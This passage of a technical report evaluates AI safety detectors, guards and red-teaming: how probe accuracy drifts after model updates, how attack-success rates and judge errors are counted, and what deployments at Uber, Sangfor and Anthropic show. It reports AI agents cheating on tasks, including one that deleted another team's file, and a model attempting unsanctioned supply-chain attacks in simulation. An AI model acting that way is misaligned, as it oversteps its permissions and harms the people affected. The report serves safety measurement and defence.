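A detector can catch noticeably fewer cases even when its AUROC falls only slightly. For Duan's high-stakes probes, AUROC fell by a median of 0.014, but the share of cases caught at a 1% false-positive rate fell by a median of 12 percentage points. Resetting the threshold would not recover that loss, but retraining probably would. In a smaller set of tests, probes retrained on the changed model regained a median of 98% of the lost AUROC.

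Retraining requires the original labelled data. Duan also tested a repair called realignment, which needs only unlabelled text. To realign a probe, a team runs the same texts through the old and new versions of the model, fits a formula that converts new activations into old ones, and applies the old probe to the converted activations. Judged by AUROC, this repaired all 111 probes that needed it. But when Shire and Kim tried two forms of realignment, one left the false-positive rate wrong by more than a factor of 1.5 in all nine first-phase cases, and the other did so in six of them. Teams therefore still have to measure a probe's false-positive rate after realigning it.

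Quantisation looks fairly safe, but Duan's results don't include the false-positive rate at an unchanged threshold. Pruning, another form of compression, removes some of the model's weights. Shire and Kim report that a concurrent study found pruning lowered the share of prompts a probe flagged at a fixed threshold. Re-scoring a thousand prompts takes so little compute that a team should do it after any compression.

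Some researchers are trying to build probes that can move between models. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) describes each text by the angles between its activations and those of several hundred reference texts. Any model can process the same reference texts, so a probe trained on these angles can run on a different model without new labels. These probes also lost less accuracy than ordinary ones after fine-tuning. When detecting unsafe replies, probes transferred between models in a group of six had an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset and 0.84 on another, compared with 0.95 and 0.87 for probes trained on the target model. On three models outside the group, the figures ranged from 0.58 to 0.88.

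*Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) found that very simple probes, based on the difference between two average activations, transferred best between models. Transferring such a probe could help a team that has deleted its training data for privacy reasons, but the team would need to set a new threshold and measure both error rates again.

### When the supplier updates the guard

A classifier guard reads text, so replacing the main model doesn't change the guard's verdict on a given message. The equivalent problem arises when the supplier updates the guard itself. OpenAI's *Moderation*, the guide to its free guard service, announces continuous upgrades and warns that rules based on the guard's scores may need recalibration. The guide's code examples request the "latest" version, and the sample response repeats that name rather than a dated version, so a team that logs the name might not notice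 an update. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* introduced a guard with recalibrated scores, so a threshold of 0.8 could stand for a different level of risk before and after the switch.

The best measurement of such a change is a few years old and concerns Perspective API, a service that scores comments for toxicity. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) resubmitted about 99,000 prompts that the service had scored by 2020. At the same threshold of 0.5, the number it rated toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. These counts don't show whether the newer version raised fewer false alarms or missed more abuse. The service's maintainers had said that scores might change without notice. Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets the shutdown for 31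 December 2026 and offers no direct help with migration, so remaining users will have to find another detector and set a new threshold for it.

Version names give only partial protection. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offered dated or numbered versions, but only two published a central list showing which version a general name currently refers to. None let outsiders verify that the system in service was the one described in its safety tests. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) names a dated version of its guard, but its test results date from that version's release in September 2024.

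A hosted guard may be updated without notice, so a team has to test it on a schedule. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, sent a fixed collection of texts to OpenAI's guard and several chat models every two weeks. They detected unannounced changes, such as an August 2025 rise in GPT-4.1's refusals of content related to Israel. A team can copy the method with its own labelled texts. If the results change and the service returns scores, the team can reset its threshold. If the service returns only verdicts, the team has to request an older version, add a second check or change supplier. A team that downloads an open guard avoids unannounced updates, since the weights stay the same until it replaces them.

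### A maintenance requirement for levels 8 and 9

The limits that level 8 requires should apply after every update as well as at launch. The written requirement should contain:

- **Triggers:** a new model or guard version, any fine-tuning or compression, and any change to the chat format or system prompt. Hosted services also need a fixed schedule, such as every two weeks.
- **Stored harmless prompts:** at least 1,000 from the team's own traffic for a 1% target, kept out of the probe's training data and replaced as the traffic changes.
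- **Labelled harmful cases:** a few hundred, divided by type of harm, because a good average can hide a large loss on one type.
- **Limits:** the highest acceptable false-positive rate and miss rate at the threshold in use.
- **Response:** a named person with authority to reset the threshold, retrain the probe or return to the previous model version, which the team must therefore keep.

The team should carry out the whole procedure once before claiming level 8. It can do this without waiting for a new release by building a probe on the supplier's previous version and moving it to the current one.

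Level 9 requires a record showing that the team has followed the procedure in service. For each update, the record should give the date, the versions, both error rates before and after, the old and new thresholds, and the decision. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a review of content moderation, likewise recommends continuously monitoring thresholds and individual harm categories across model versions. If a team installs an update and skips the tests, the maintenance cap returns its detector to level 6, even after years of reliable service. If the team discovers an unannounced update late, it should also re-examine the traffic since its last successful test, because the detector may have been missing harmful requests.

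## Red-teaming campaigns and interviews with the people who run them

A team that reruns stored prompts after an update can see whether known error rates have changed, but it learns nothing about attacks it has never tried. Red-teaming campaigns look for those attacks. A team may use the results to claim that a system has a particular fault or that such faults are rare, but the second claim needs far more evidence.

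One example proves that a fault exists. If a bank's assistant gives one customer another customer's address, it has that fault even if 9,999 other attempts to get an address failed. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) calls this use of red-teaming an "existence proof", which doesn't depend on a success rate.

A claim that faults are rare also covers attempts nobody has made yet. To support it, the team has to define the population of attempts by specifying which harmful goals count, how skilled the attackers are and how many attempts they get. It needs a sampling method, because testers who choose their own goals may skip the ones where the system is weak. It also needs to set a stopping rule in advance, because a team that stops after its first day without a successful attack will always end with a day of no successful attacks, however weak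 the system is.

### Large campaigns

Microsoft's red team described its work on more than 100 products in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, January 2025). The paper offers lessons and case studies instead of a failure rate, and one lesson is that red-teaming is not safety benchmarking.

The security company Gray Swan pays members of the public to attack AI models whose names it hides during the contest. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 as a public record of safety tests, covers 19 such competitions since September 2024, with over $1 million in prizes. Kahn (2026) reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* another $300,000 in prize money for the new version. The table below adds two earlier competitions, using figures from Gray Swan (2025) and Gray Swan's *Latest News*.

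| Competition | Testers | Attempts | Successful attempts | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions by agents, March–April 2025 | Not stated | 1.8 million | 62,000 (3.4%) | 22 |
| Instructions hidden in material that agents read, reported March 2026 | 464 | Over 272,000 | Some against every model | 13 |
| Hazard Hunt, November 2026 | 4,508 | 5.7 million | 157,308 (2.8%) | 26 |

The competitions are strong evidence that outsiders can find faults in current models, but weak evidence of how common those faults are, because the testers chose their own attacks and had a financial reason to concentrate on whatever worked. The fall from 3.4% to 2.8% doesn't show that models became safer, since the models, goals and testers all changed. Comparing models within one competition is fairer. In November, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for NVIDIA's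 Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

Results also depend heavily on who does the testing. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 testers in November (26%) succeeded even once, although the average tester sent more than 1,200 messages. Two testers picked at random from the 4,508 would both have failed about 55% of the time. Some of the unsuccessful testers may have given up after a few messages, so a committed pair would probably do better, but a small team should still get little reassurance when one or two testers find nothing.

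The tracker also contains 17 benchmarks that Gray Swan's staff wrote and ran. One measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one case, an agent that had to free space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. Cheating rates ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

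A gap that large is informative, but the low scores need careful interpretation. An average of 0.8% over 25 scenarios could mean that a model cheats in 0.8% of runs in every scenario, or in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the others. A team whose product resembles that scenario would have a serious problem. The title of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, extends the inference to higher-stakes settings. That is plausible, but a benchmark of ordinary tasks doesn't test it.

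Gray Swan keeps its benchmark questions private so that developers can't train on them, which also prevents outsiders from checking whether the questions are good. It also has a commercial interest, since its *Latest News* names Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models it rates, as users of its platform. The tracker has an independence policy. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported widespread questions about the independence of outside evaluators in general and the state of their science.

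### One attempt or many

An attack success rate usually measures the share of harmful goals that an attacker achieved, while Gray Swan's competition figures measure the share of attempts that worked. The difference matters because an attacker can try again. If one attempt at a goal succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, then:

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

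On the tracker's test of jailbreaks that seek help with chemical weapons, GPT-6.2 Astra's score for a single attempt is 1.4%. Suppose an attacker makes 50 attempts at every goal. The result depends on how the 1.4% is spread over the goals:

- If every goal has the same 1.4% chance, the attacker achieves 1 − 0.986⁵⁰, or about 51% of them.
- If 1.4% of the goals always succeed and the rest never do, the attacker still achieves 1.4%.

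Any other spread gives a result between these two, so a system with this single-attempt score could score anywhere from 1.4% to 51% after 50 attempts. An attacker who learns from each refusal could do even better.

Measurements on an older model, Llama 2 7B Chat from 2023, show how large the effect can be. Chu and colleagues sent it 160 plainly worded requests once each and reported success on 31%. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same requests 50 times each and got at least one success on 83%. They also used a different judge and a setting that makes answers more random, so repetition may not explain the whole difference. In a more controlled test on Llama 2 models, they kept the requests the same and varied the settings. The single-attempt success rate stayed near 20% except at the most random settings, while the rate for 49 attempts rose as answers became more random.

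Published comparisons sometimes mix the two kinds of rate. One study that Chouldechova and colleagues examined reported 89% for its own attack, based on the best of 392 answers per goal, and 31% for a rival, based on one answer per goal. With 392 independent answers, even an attack with a 1% chance of success per answer would succeed at least once 98% of the time. The new attack may still be better, but the comparison doesn't establish it. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a new attack show that it beats repeating the plain request the same number of times.

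The same competition results can produce both alarming and reassuring numbers. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou (2025) gave a 100% success rate for attacks on agents in Gray Swan's arena, but also a rate of one violation per 25 chats, or 4%. The first figure presumably measures whether anyone eventually succeeded, and the second how often a typical chat led to a violation. A team that expects persistent attackers should plan around the first figure and report its own results at several attack budgets, as Alfano and colleagues did.

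### Errors by automated judges

Large campaigns produce too many answers for people to read, so their success rates depend on a judge model. If a is the true success rate, d the judge's detection rate and f its false-positive rate, then on average:

reported rate = d × a + f × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems are equally vulnerable and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. The values of d and f below follow from their figures.

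| | d | f | True rate | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 76% | 16% | 50% | 46% |
| System B | 90% | 30% | 50% | 60% |

System B looks much less safe, but only because the judge makes different mistakes on its answers. A team that knows d and f can correct for this:

a = (reported rate − f) / (d − f)

For System B this gives (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 50%. The team has to measure d and f separately for each model and each kind of attack by having people label a sample of the answers.

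As with detectors, false positives matter most when real cases are rare. If 0.3% of attempts succeed, a judge that recognises 90% of successes and has a false-positive rate of 1% would produce a measured success rate of about 1.3%, and nearly four in five of the successes it counted would be false. Repeated attempts make this worse, because if the judge's mistakes are independent, a completely safe system would appear to fail on 39% of goals after 50 attempts at each.

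Judges make different mistakes on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook one type of safe answer from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Attacks that add nonsense strings to a request may also cause confused answers that a judge marks as harmful.

Sometimes the fault is in the requests. The 160 "harmful" requests to Llama 2 included one for tips on using adult dating apps, which a model can answer without breaking any reasonable rule. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten requests about political activities with OpenAI's policy and found that answering one would clearly violate it, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. A high success rate on such requests is not evidence that a model is unsafe. Developers face the same problem with their own tests, and Anthropic's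 *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) says that a safety claim is only as sound as the evaluation supporting it.

### Repeating a campaign

To repeat a campaign, a second team needs the requests, the model version and its settings, the number of attempts, the judge and the rule for counting success. Published work often omits some of these. Chouldechova and colleagues found that studies frequently define success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of their published code. They had to run new experiments because the stored data from earlier ones weren't detailed enough to reanalyse. A team should save every attempt and every answer, including the failures, with the judge's verdict on each.

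Reproducing a single fault is easier than reproducing a rate, but one rerun isn't enough. Suppose an attack works in 10% of attempts and an engineer changes the system prompt to stop it. By the same arithmetic as for a detector's misses, the team needs 29 failed attempts in a row to be 95% confident that the success rate has fallen. The team should also rerun the attack before the repair to learn how often it originally worked.

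### Interviews on how organisations run red teams

Even a well-designed campaign can fail if the organisation doesn't want to hear the results. For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or closely related work. Most worked for technology companies or universities, and a few worked on government projects. The researchers coded the transcripts for recurring themes and identified three ways organisations weaken red-teaming.

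The first problem was resistance to findings that would be expensive to fix. Eleven interviewees described red-teaming that began only after developers had built the product, and four described testing just before release. One tester's team broke into the systems behind a weather prediction product and found a weakness in its basic design that the defenders couldn't repair. Managers ordered the team to stop. Another tester's boss hinted on the fifth day that the defending team should win.

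Ren and colleagues call the second problem inertia. Testers who worked closely with the model's developers tended to attack it in ways the developers expected. One manager told testers to skip published attacks because the engineers would already have fixed them, so nobody checked whether they had.

The third problem was aiming to do only what regulators would notice. Some testers spent their time checking whether a model would produce any of the four or five thousand words on a government list. An engineer at an online shopping company said it would "aim to be the second least" compliant in the industry's safety ranking.

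Red teams were often junior and outnumbered. In one government project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Most companies offered no formal psychological support to people who read or watched harmful material all day. These conditions affect the results as well as the staff, because junior testers are easier to overrule.

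The study can show that these problems occur but not how common they are. The researchers recruited through social networks and personal referrals, more than half the interviewees had under a year's experience, and all worked in China, where content rules differ from those elsewhere. The researchers also relied on testers' accounts and didn't interview the managers who had overruled the testers. Still, an adopting team can easily check itself for the same problems by asking whether the red team started before the launch date was fixed and whether anyone has the authority to delay the launch.

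### Interviews on datasets and judges

For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) asked 22 practitioners in eight countries how they build collections of attack prompts and decide whether an attack has worked. Twelve had created their own collections and ten had reused existing ones. The interviewers read each person's published work beforehand so they could ask about specific decisions.

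Twenty of the 22 treated red-teaming as a search for as many successful prompts as possible. Nineteen studied single messages, although harmful requests can be easier to hide in a longer conversation. None had worked with experts outside computer science on red-teaming, even though one remarked that judging an answer about poison gas requires a professional.

People who reused a collection of prompts usually accepted its definition of harm, along with its faults. One participant found that the more than 100 harmful actions listed in a popular collection were mostly rewordings of the same few. Another removed 100 copyright prompts from a different collection because he disagreed with their labels. An adopting team should read a collection before using it, since a thousand prompts may cover far fewer distinct harms.

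Practitioners were uneasy about automated judges but used them anyway. One had run a competition with more than two million interactions, far too many to check by hand. Others complained that a judge could score the same prompt differently at different times, and that researchers rarely tested a judge before relying on it. Some answers were hard for anyone to classify, such as when a model refuses and then helps, or answers a question about bombs with instructions that wouldn't work. Eight participants included some human checking, but most had no particular criteria for choosing the checkers.

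Fifteen of the participants were doctoral students, and only three of the 16 industry practitioners invited agreed to take part. The study is therefore better evidence of how researchers build public test collections than of how companies privately test their products. Small teams often start from these public collections, so the study is still relevant to them.

### Reassurance without assurance

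Both interview studies support a common criticism of red-teaming, that it can reassure people without good grounds. Ren and colleagues warn that a red team may find little because its organisation discourages rigorous testing, and that the exercise can become a symbolic gesture to satisfy regulators. Readers of the final report can't tell whether the team found little for these reasons or because the system is safe. The risk is greatest when a company announces that it red-teamed a product but doesn't publish the goals, the effort or the failures.

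Defenders of red-teaming reply that its purpose is to find faults so that engineers can fix them. A campaign that finds ten serious faults is useful even if nobody knows how many remain. One practitioner whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed cared mainly about what happens after an attack succeeds, and looked for ways to find and repair faults on a large scale.

The reply is convincing for campaigns that lead to repairs, but it doesn't support the claim that a product is safe because testers found nothing. A team can check how much its testers miss by planting a few known faults in a test copy of the product without telling them. If they find only two of five, their finding no other faults is weak evidence that the product is safe. Planted faults may be easier or harder to find than real ones, so this gives only a rough estimate.

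### Tools for a small team

Several open-source tools automate parts of a campaign. NVIDIA's garak sends a model a library of known attacks and counts how many succeed. Microsoft's PyRIT lets programmers build their own campaigns from attackers, targets and judges. Petri uses language models to simulate whole scenarios, including the results of the agent's actions, so a destructive command does no real damage. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes how the institute used Petri to test a model before its release.

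The institute switched off the classifiers that normally block cyber misuse to see what the model would attempt on its own. An adopting team usually wants to test with its guards, system prompt and tools in place, since that is what an attacker will face.

Running stored attacks takes basic programming skill. Choosing goals that matter for the product, connecting the tool to the whole system and checking the judge take more experience and knowledge of the product. This may be why 11 of the 15 testers in the main part of Ren and colleagues' study had high hopes for automated tools but didn't rely on the available ones, which they described as inaccurate or unsuited to their needs.

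A small team can start without special tools by writing 50 harmful goals specific to its product, sending each one 20 times in plain words, and reading every answer that isn't a refusal. This is the baseline a more elaborate tool has to beat. Teams that use a hosted model should ask the provider for permission first. One practitioner told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues that OpenAI had flagged their lab's red-teaming as a violation of its terms and then cut off the lab's access.

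Ready-made attacks and simple repetition may miss harm that builds up over a long conversation, requests that mix several languages, and answers that are harmful only to particular users, such as children. They also can't reveal a harm that nobody thought to include among the goals. To find these problems, a team needs people who know its users, and ideally some of the users themselves.

### Levels for finding faults and for showing that they are rare

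Red-teaming reaches level 6 as a way to find faults to fix. Microsoft's staff and several of the testers in China worked on complete products, and the public competitions show that people who don't work for the developers can find faults in current models. This claim holds even if a campaign misses some faults. False successes would undermine it, but the team can remove them by reading the transcripts and repeating the attacks. A team with a new product starts at level 4, reaches level 5 after a campaign with realistic attackers, and reaches level 6 when the findings go to engineers who repair the faults and test the repairs. Level 7 would require a limited live trial in which the team compares its findings with what real users do.

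Red-teaming is at level 3 for showing that faults are rare. Benchmarks such as Gray Swan's measure success rates on fixed sets of goals with a stated number of attempts, but those goals don't represent what any particular product's attackers would try. The cap for representative labelled data limits most teams to level 4. To go higher, a team would have to draw its goals from a defined list, fix the number of attempts and the stopping rule in advance, and measure its judge's errors. Its claim would then cover only attackers with the skill and persistence it tested.

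## Reports from systems in use

Reports from systems in use cover real customers and traffic, whereas red-teaming relies on recruited attackers. They can therefore show that a technique runs at scale, what it costs and how long it delays each answer. However, the company that built or sells the technique usually writes the report. Such reports seldom include the number of harmful cases the system missed, earlier attempts that failed, or measurements by anyone outside the company.

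Companies often publish the share of traffic that a detector flags. Suppose a detector flags 0.05% of requests, and 0.01% of requests are harmful. Its false-positive rate is about 0.04% if it catches every harmful request and 0.05% if it catches none. The published figure therefore shows that the detector flags few harmless requests, but not how many harmful ones it misses.

### Personal data at Rakuten

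Rakuten wanted to filter personal data out of the messages customers send to its AI agents. It did not want to train detectors on real customer data, so Goodfire trained them on messages written by language models and tested them on real messages from Rakuten's service. The detectors use activations from Llama 3.1 8B, which runs alongside the agent's main model. They label each token as part of a name, an address, a phone number, an email address or none of these. The system splits messages into pieces of at most 128 tokens because probes work less well on long inputs.

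The SAE probes found more of the personal data in real messages than any probe on raw activations, and they lost less accuracy when moved from artificial to real messages. DeBERTa, a much smaller language model that the team had fine-tuned for the task, tied with them when a detector had to mark exactly the right tokens and did better when marking half of them was enough. The looser measure arguably matters more to a company that wants to avoid misses, because it shows whether the detector found an address at all.

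The best probe cost about a tenth as much as prompting GPT-5 Mini and about a five-hundredth as much as prompting Claude Opus 4.1, with similar accuracy. These figures use 2025 prices, so a team should recalculate them with current ones. An ordinary probe on the same model costs about as much as the SAE probe, so the saving comes from the small model rather than the SAE. DeBERTa should be even cheaper than either probe.

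The SAE probe on Llama 3.1 8B found personal data with an F1 of 96%, compared with 51% when the researchers asked the model itself to find it, so a small model's activations can be far more useful than its answers. However, DeBERTa is the fairer comparison for the probe, because the prompted model, unlike the probe, had no training examples.

Goodfire accepts that fine-tuning is the better choice in some settings. It argues that a team already running the second model can add another probe with almost no extra computation and without affecting the existing ones. To add a category with DeBERTa, the team must either retrain it, which may harm its performance on the old categories, or run another model. A company with dozens of rules could reasonably prefer probes, but for a single rule DeBERTa looks simpler.

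Rakuten deployed the SAE probes after these tests. The published error measurements predate the deployment, so they do not show what the probes have missed in use.

### Why the result differs from other SAE studies

Kantamneni and colleagues and the Google DeepMind team had found that SAE classifiers did no better than ordinary probes, and often worse on unfamiliar data. Goodfire offers four possible reasons for its different result, and its additional tests help narrow them down.

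| Proposed reason | Evidence from Goodfire's other tests |
|---|---|
| The training and test data differed more than in earlier studies | SAE probes also won on familiar data in Japanese and in mixed-language text, so this can't be the whole reason |
| The SAE had only 8 features per activation entry, while most earlier ones had 32 | The SAE in the Japanese-only test had 32 and still won |
| The task was to label tokens, not whole texts | SAE probes had no advantage on English-only data, although the task was the same |
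| Much of the text was Japanese, which Llama 3.1 8B does not officially support | This fits all the results by language |

Language is the best-supported explanation, but these tests do not prove it. The single-language tests used different SAEs, and the Japanese one also used a different version of Llama. Goodfire had included Japanese text in the SAE's training data, which may be why its features worked across languages while the "living room" feature in the earlier study failed on French.

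This result gives a team with an English-only product little reason to use an SAE. For a team whose users write in a language that its small model handles poorly, an SAE is worth testing alongside a fine-tuned model such as DeBERTa.

### A guard for Uber's agents

Most guards screen for harmful content, but a company may also want its agent to refuse requests outside its job, such as a medical question to a ride-booking assistant. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes such a guard at Uber. The guard is a prompted judge, in which Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, receives a written description of what the agent may do and outputs "allow" or "block". It checks both the user's message and the agent's reply.

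The engineers tested several kinds of instructions on 2,000 benchmark messages, of which the judge should have blocked 996.

| Instructions | Wrongly approved, of 996 | Wrongly blocked, of 1,004 |
|---|---|---|
| General description of the agent | 249 | 37 |
| List of allowed requests | 99 | 37 |
| The same list, revised after studying the errors | 47 | 36 |
| List of forbidden requests only | 488 | 87 |
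| Lists of allowed and forbidden requests | 20 | 82 |

A list of forbidden requests worked badly on its own because nobody can list everything outside an agent's job. But the benchmark is biased towards lists of allowed requests, because the engineers used such a list to decide which messages the judge should block. Revising the list also improved results on messages not used in the revision, so fitting the test does not explain the whole gain.

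Pal and colleagues report that, in live use, the guard wrongly blocks under 1% of legitimate messages and wrongly allows under 2% of those it should block. They do not give the number of messages behind these rates. Even if the guard missed none, it would take about 150 messages that should be blocked to support a miss rate below 2%.

The way Uber labels live messages may also hide some misses. A stronger model first judges a sample without seeing the guard's decision. People then review the cases where the two models disagree, but only some of those where they agree. If both models make the same mistake, as Yang found judges often do, the error may never reach a reviewer.

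The guard also rejects any prompt over 4,096 tokens before the judge reads it. It rejected 2.1% of 23,738 production prompts, or about 500, for this reason. If most of these were legitimate, the length limit alone turns away more legitimate requests than the published rate of under 1% suggests.

The evidence on speed is more convincing. With one processor handling 5 to 50 requests a second, the median check took 19 to 25 milliseconds, and 90% finished within about 61 milliseconds, not counting network delays. Uber achieved this by having the model produce a single token and reusing the computation for the instructions, which make up about 93% of the input. A prompted judge can therefore be fast enough for live chat, at least when its rules are fixed and messages are short.

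Uber chose a model that missed more attacks in order to meet its speed and accuracy targets. In tests for one of its agents, the chosen model approved 15% of general attacks, compared with 7% for the smaller Qwen3-8B. But Qwen3-8B blocked between 7% and 15% of legitimate requests, depending on the test set, while the chosen model blocked at most 1%.

The engineers also had six language models try to get past the guard over several turns. It blocked over 85% of attacks by the strongest attacker even when that attacker had the full list of allowed requests, and at least 90% in the other tests. These figures probably overstate how well the guard works, because the attacking models refused to write between 17% and 71% of the opening attacks. The tests did not cover instructions hidden in documents or harmful actions that an agent takes before it replies.

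Uber's release process is worth copying. New rules first run in shadow mode, then block a limited share of traffic, and the old version stays available in case something goes wrong. Pal and colleagues warn that a change in the block rate doesn't measure errors, though it is a reason to investigate.

### Sangfor's automatic updates

Guards need retraining after release because new attacks appear. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese security company Sangfor automated most of this work for a 1.7-billion-parameter guard that went live on 30 March 2026.

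A round starts when a customer report, an internal test or a search for unusual messages reveals a new threat. Security staff confirm it and supply at least 30 examples. Language models then write and check about 4,000 harmful and harmless training messages. The system keeps 50% to 70% of these, including every message that the current guard classifies wrongly or with low confidence, and retrains the guard on them and all earlier data. The new version goes live if its F1 is at least 95% on the new threat and has fallen by no more than five points on any earlier one.

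A round takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process. Between April and June 2026 the system closed 14 of 15 new threats. The other, an attack in a language with little training data, stayed open because the models that write the examples are weak in such languages.

"Closed" means only that a new version passed the test, so attackers may still succeed. Sangfor's staff could previously handle three or four threats a month, or 9 to 12 in three months, so the clearest gain is in labour and speed rather than in the number of threats handled.

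Ming and colleagues published detailed error rates for two of the threats, from which these counts follow:

| Threat and guard version | Harmful messages missed | Harmless messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Help with gambling, March version | 205 of 357 | 71 of 399 |
| Help with gambling, after its update | 4 of 357 | 6 of 399 |
| Harmful requests in role-play, March version | 33 of 1,260 | 430 of 643 |
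| Harmful requests in role-play, after its update | 29 of 1,260 | 11 of 643 |

The updates clearly worked on these test sets. For role-play, nearly all the improvement came from fewer false alarms. But Sangfor built the sets mainly from cases that an earlier guard got wrong, so the results are weak evidence of error rates on ordinary traffic and probably make the March version look worse than it was.

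Three further sets contained only harmful messages, which the researchers took from published attacks or created by reproducing them. With no harmless messages to flag, F1 depends only on the detection rate:

detection rate = F1 / (2 − F1)

The final version's high F1 scores of 94%, 97% and 92% therefore still correspond to miss rates of about 11%, 6% and 14%.

The paper gives neither the volume of traffic nor the guard's overall miss rate. The 15 threats include only those that somebody noticed, because an update starts only after an attack is reported or detected.

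Other teams would find the procedure more useful than the guard, because Sangfor's categories of harm follow local content rules and include damage to the country's reputation. For example, the guard is meant to block a question about hot pot that assumes Chongqing belongs to South Korea. The procedure handles only single messages or single exchanges, so a team with a multi-turn agent would have to extend it.

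### Google's and Anthropic's own systems

Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the probes Google now uses in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. This is good evidence that probes can run in a very large service, but the published error rates come from test sets. The selected probe missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, and a judge based on Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%.

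Anthropic has published more about live traffic. Its Constitutional Classifiers screen conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that, in a test on 5,000 conversations from Anthropic's chatbot, the first system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

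*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares four later set-ups. The last column counts attack methods that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the first row | Live requests refused | Serious attacks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
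| Cheap classifier, then an accurate one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The last system ran in shadow mode on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. Its probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system combined both scores to make the final decision. The reduction in computation is large and convincing. A false-alarm rate of at most 0.05% is also impressive, though only for a narrow group of topics.

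The improvement in refusals is smaller than it appears. The paper compares 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but its own figure for the older design is 0.073%, and two of the other systems refused fewer requests than the final system.

The results on attacks are less certain. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious attack. Because they found only one, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand attempts, a range that includes the rates for all the other systems. Paid public testers may also be weaker than the attackers who matter most. The paid testers found no method that got detailed answers to all eight questions from the system with two classifiers, but experts outside the programme did so with considerable effort and automated tools.

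Anthropic also runs monitors that translate a model's internal activity into text to look for bad behaviour by the model itself, which may not appear in its written reasoning. Lindsey says this work has become more urgent because newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, but the monitors are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence. This caution does not apply to the weapons probe, which has a narrower task and is backed by a classifier. The British AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) likewise describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

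### What the laboratories have that other teams lack

An adopting team can copy a laboratory's design much more easily than the resources behind it.

| Resource | How a laboratory used it | Nearest substitute for an adopting team |
|---|---|---|
| Large volumes of live traffic | Anthropic measured refusals for a month before relying on the system | A sample of its own traffic, if its privacy promises allow this |
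| Expert labels | Cybersecurity specialists labelled prompts for Google | A few hundred cases labelled by staff who know the product |
| Many skilled attackers | Anthropic paid outsiders to attack its classifiers | A short campaign with goals specific to the product |
| The main model's activations | Both companies probe the models they serve | Open weights on its own servers, or a second model |
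| Control over model updates | Both companies can test a probe before releasing a new model | Open weights, which change only when the team replaces them |

Attack testing may be the hardest to replace. At an assumed $50 an hour, 1,736 hours would cost about $87,000, and a team would have to repeat part of the work after major changes. The gap between frontier laboratories and other teams may also be growing. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company has met its goal of building an internal method for finding attacks that at least matches the combined efforts of its hundreds of paid testers. Anthropic made this assessment itself by comparing its automated system with test programmes that ran from April to September 2026.

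The British and US government AI institutes and the research organisation FAR.AI have also attacked various versions of Anthropic's classifiers to test them, although the counts in the table above come from Anthropic's own programme. Few teams adopting classifiers could get this kind of outside testing.

### Undercurrent and the engineering gap

Undercurrent, the open-source library that runs probes on live requests in vLLM, also works with Hugging Face Transformers, a common library for running models. A probe can run "inline", where it can stop an answer, or in the background, where it only records its results.

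In Llama-type models, vLLM keeps the activation vector in two parts, and simple code would save only one of them. A probe trained on the full vector would then produce meaningless scores without any error message, so a team could easily overlook the problem. The library solves it. Khatri tested for this by running small models in both programs and checking that the saved activations matched to within 0.1%. A team that writes its own software should run the same test.

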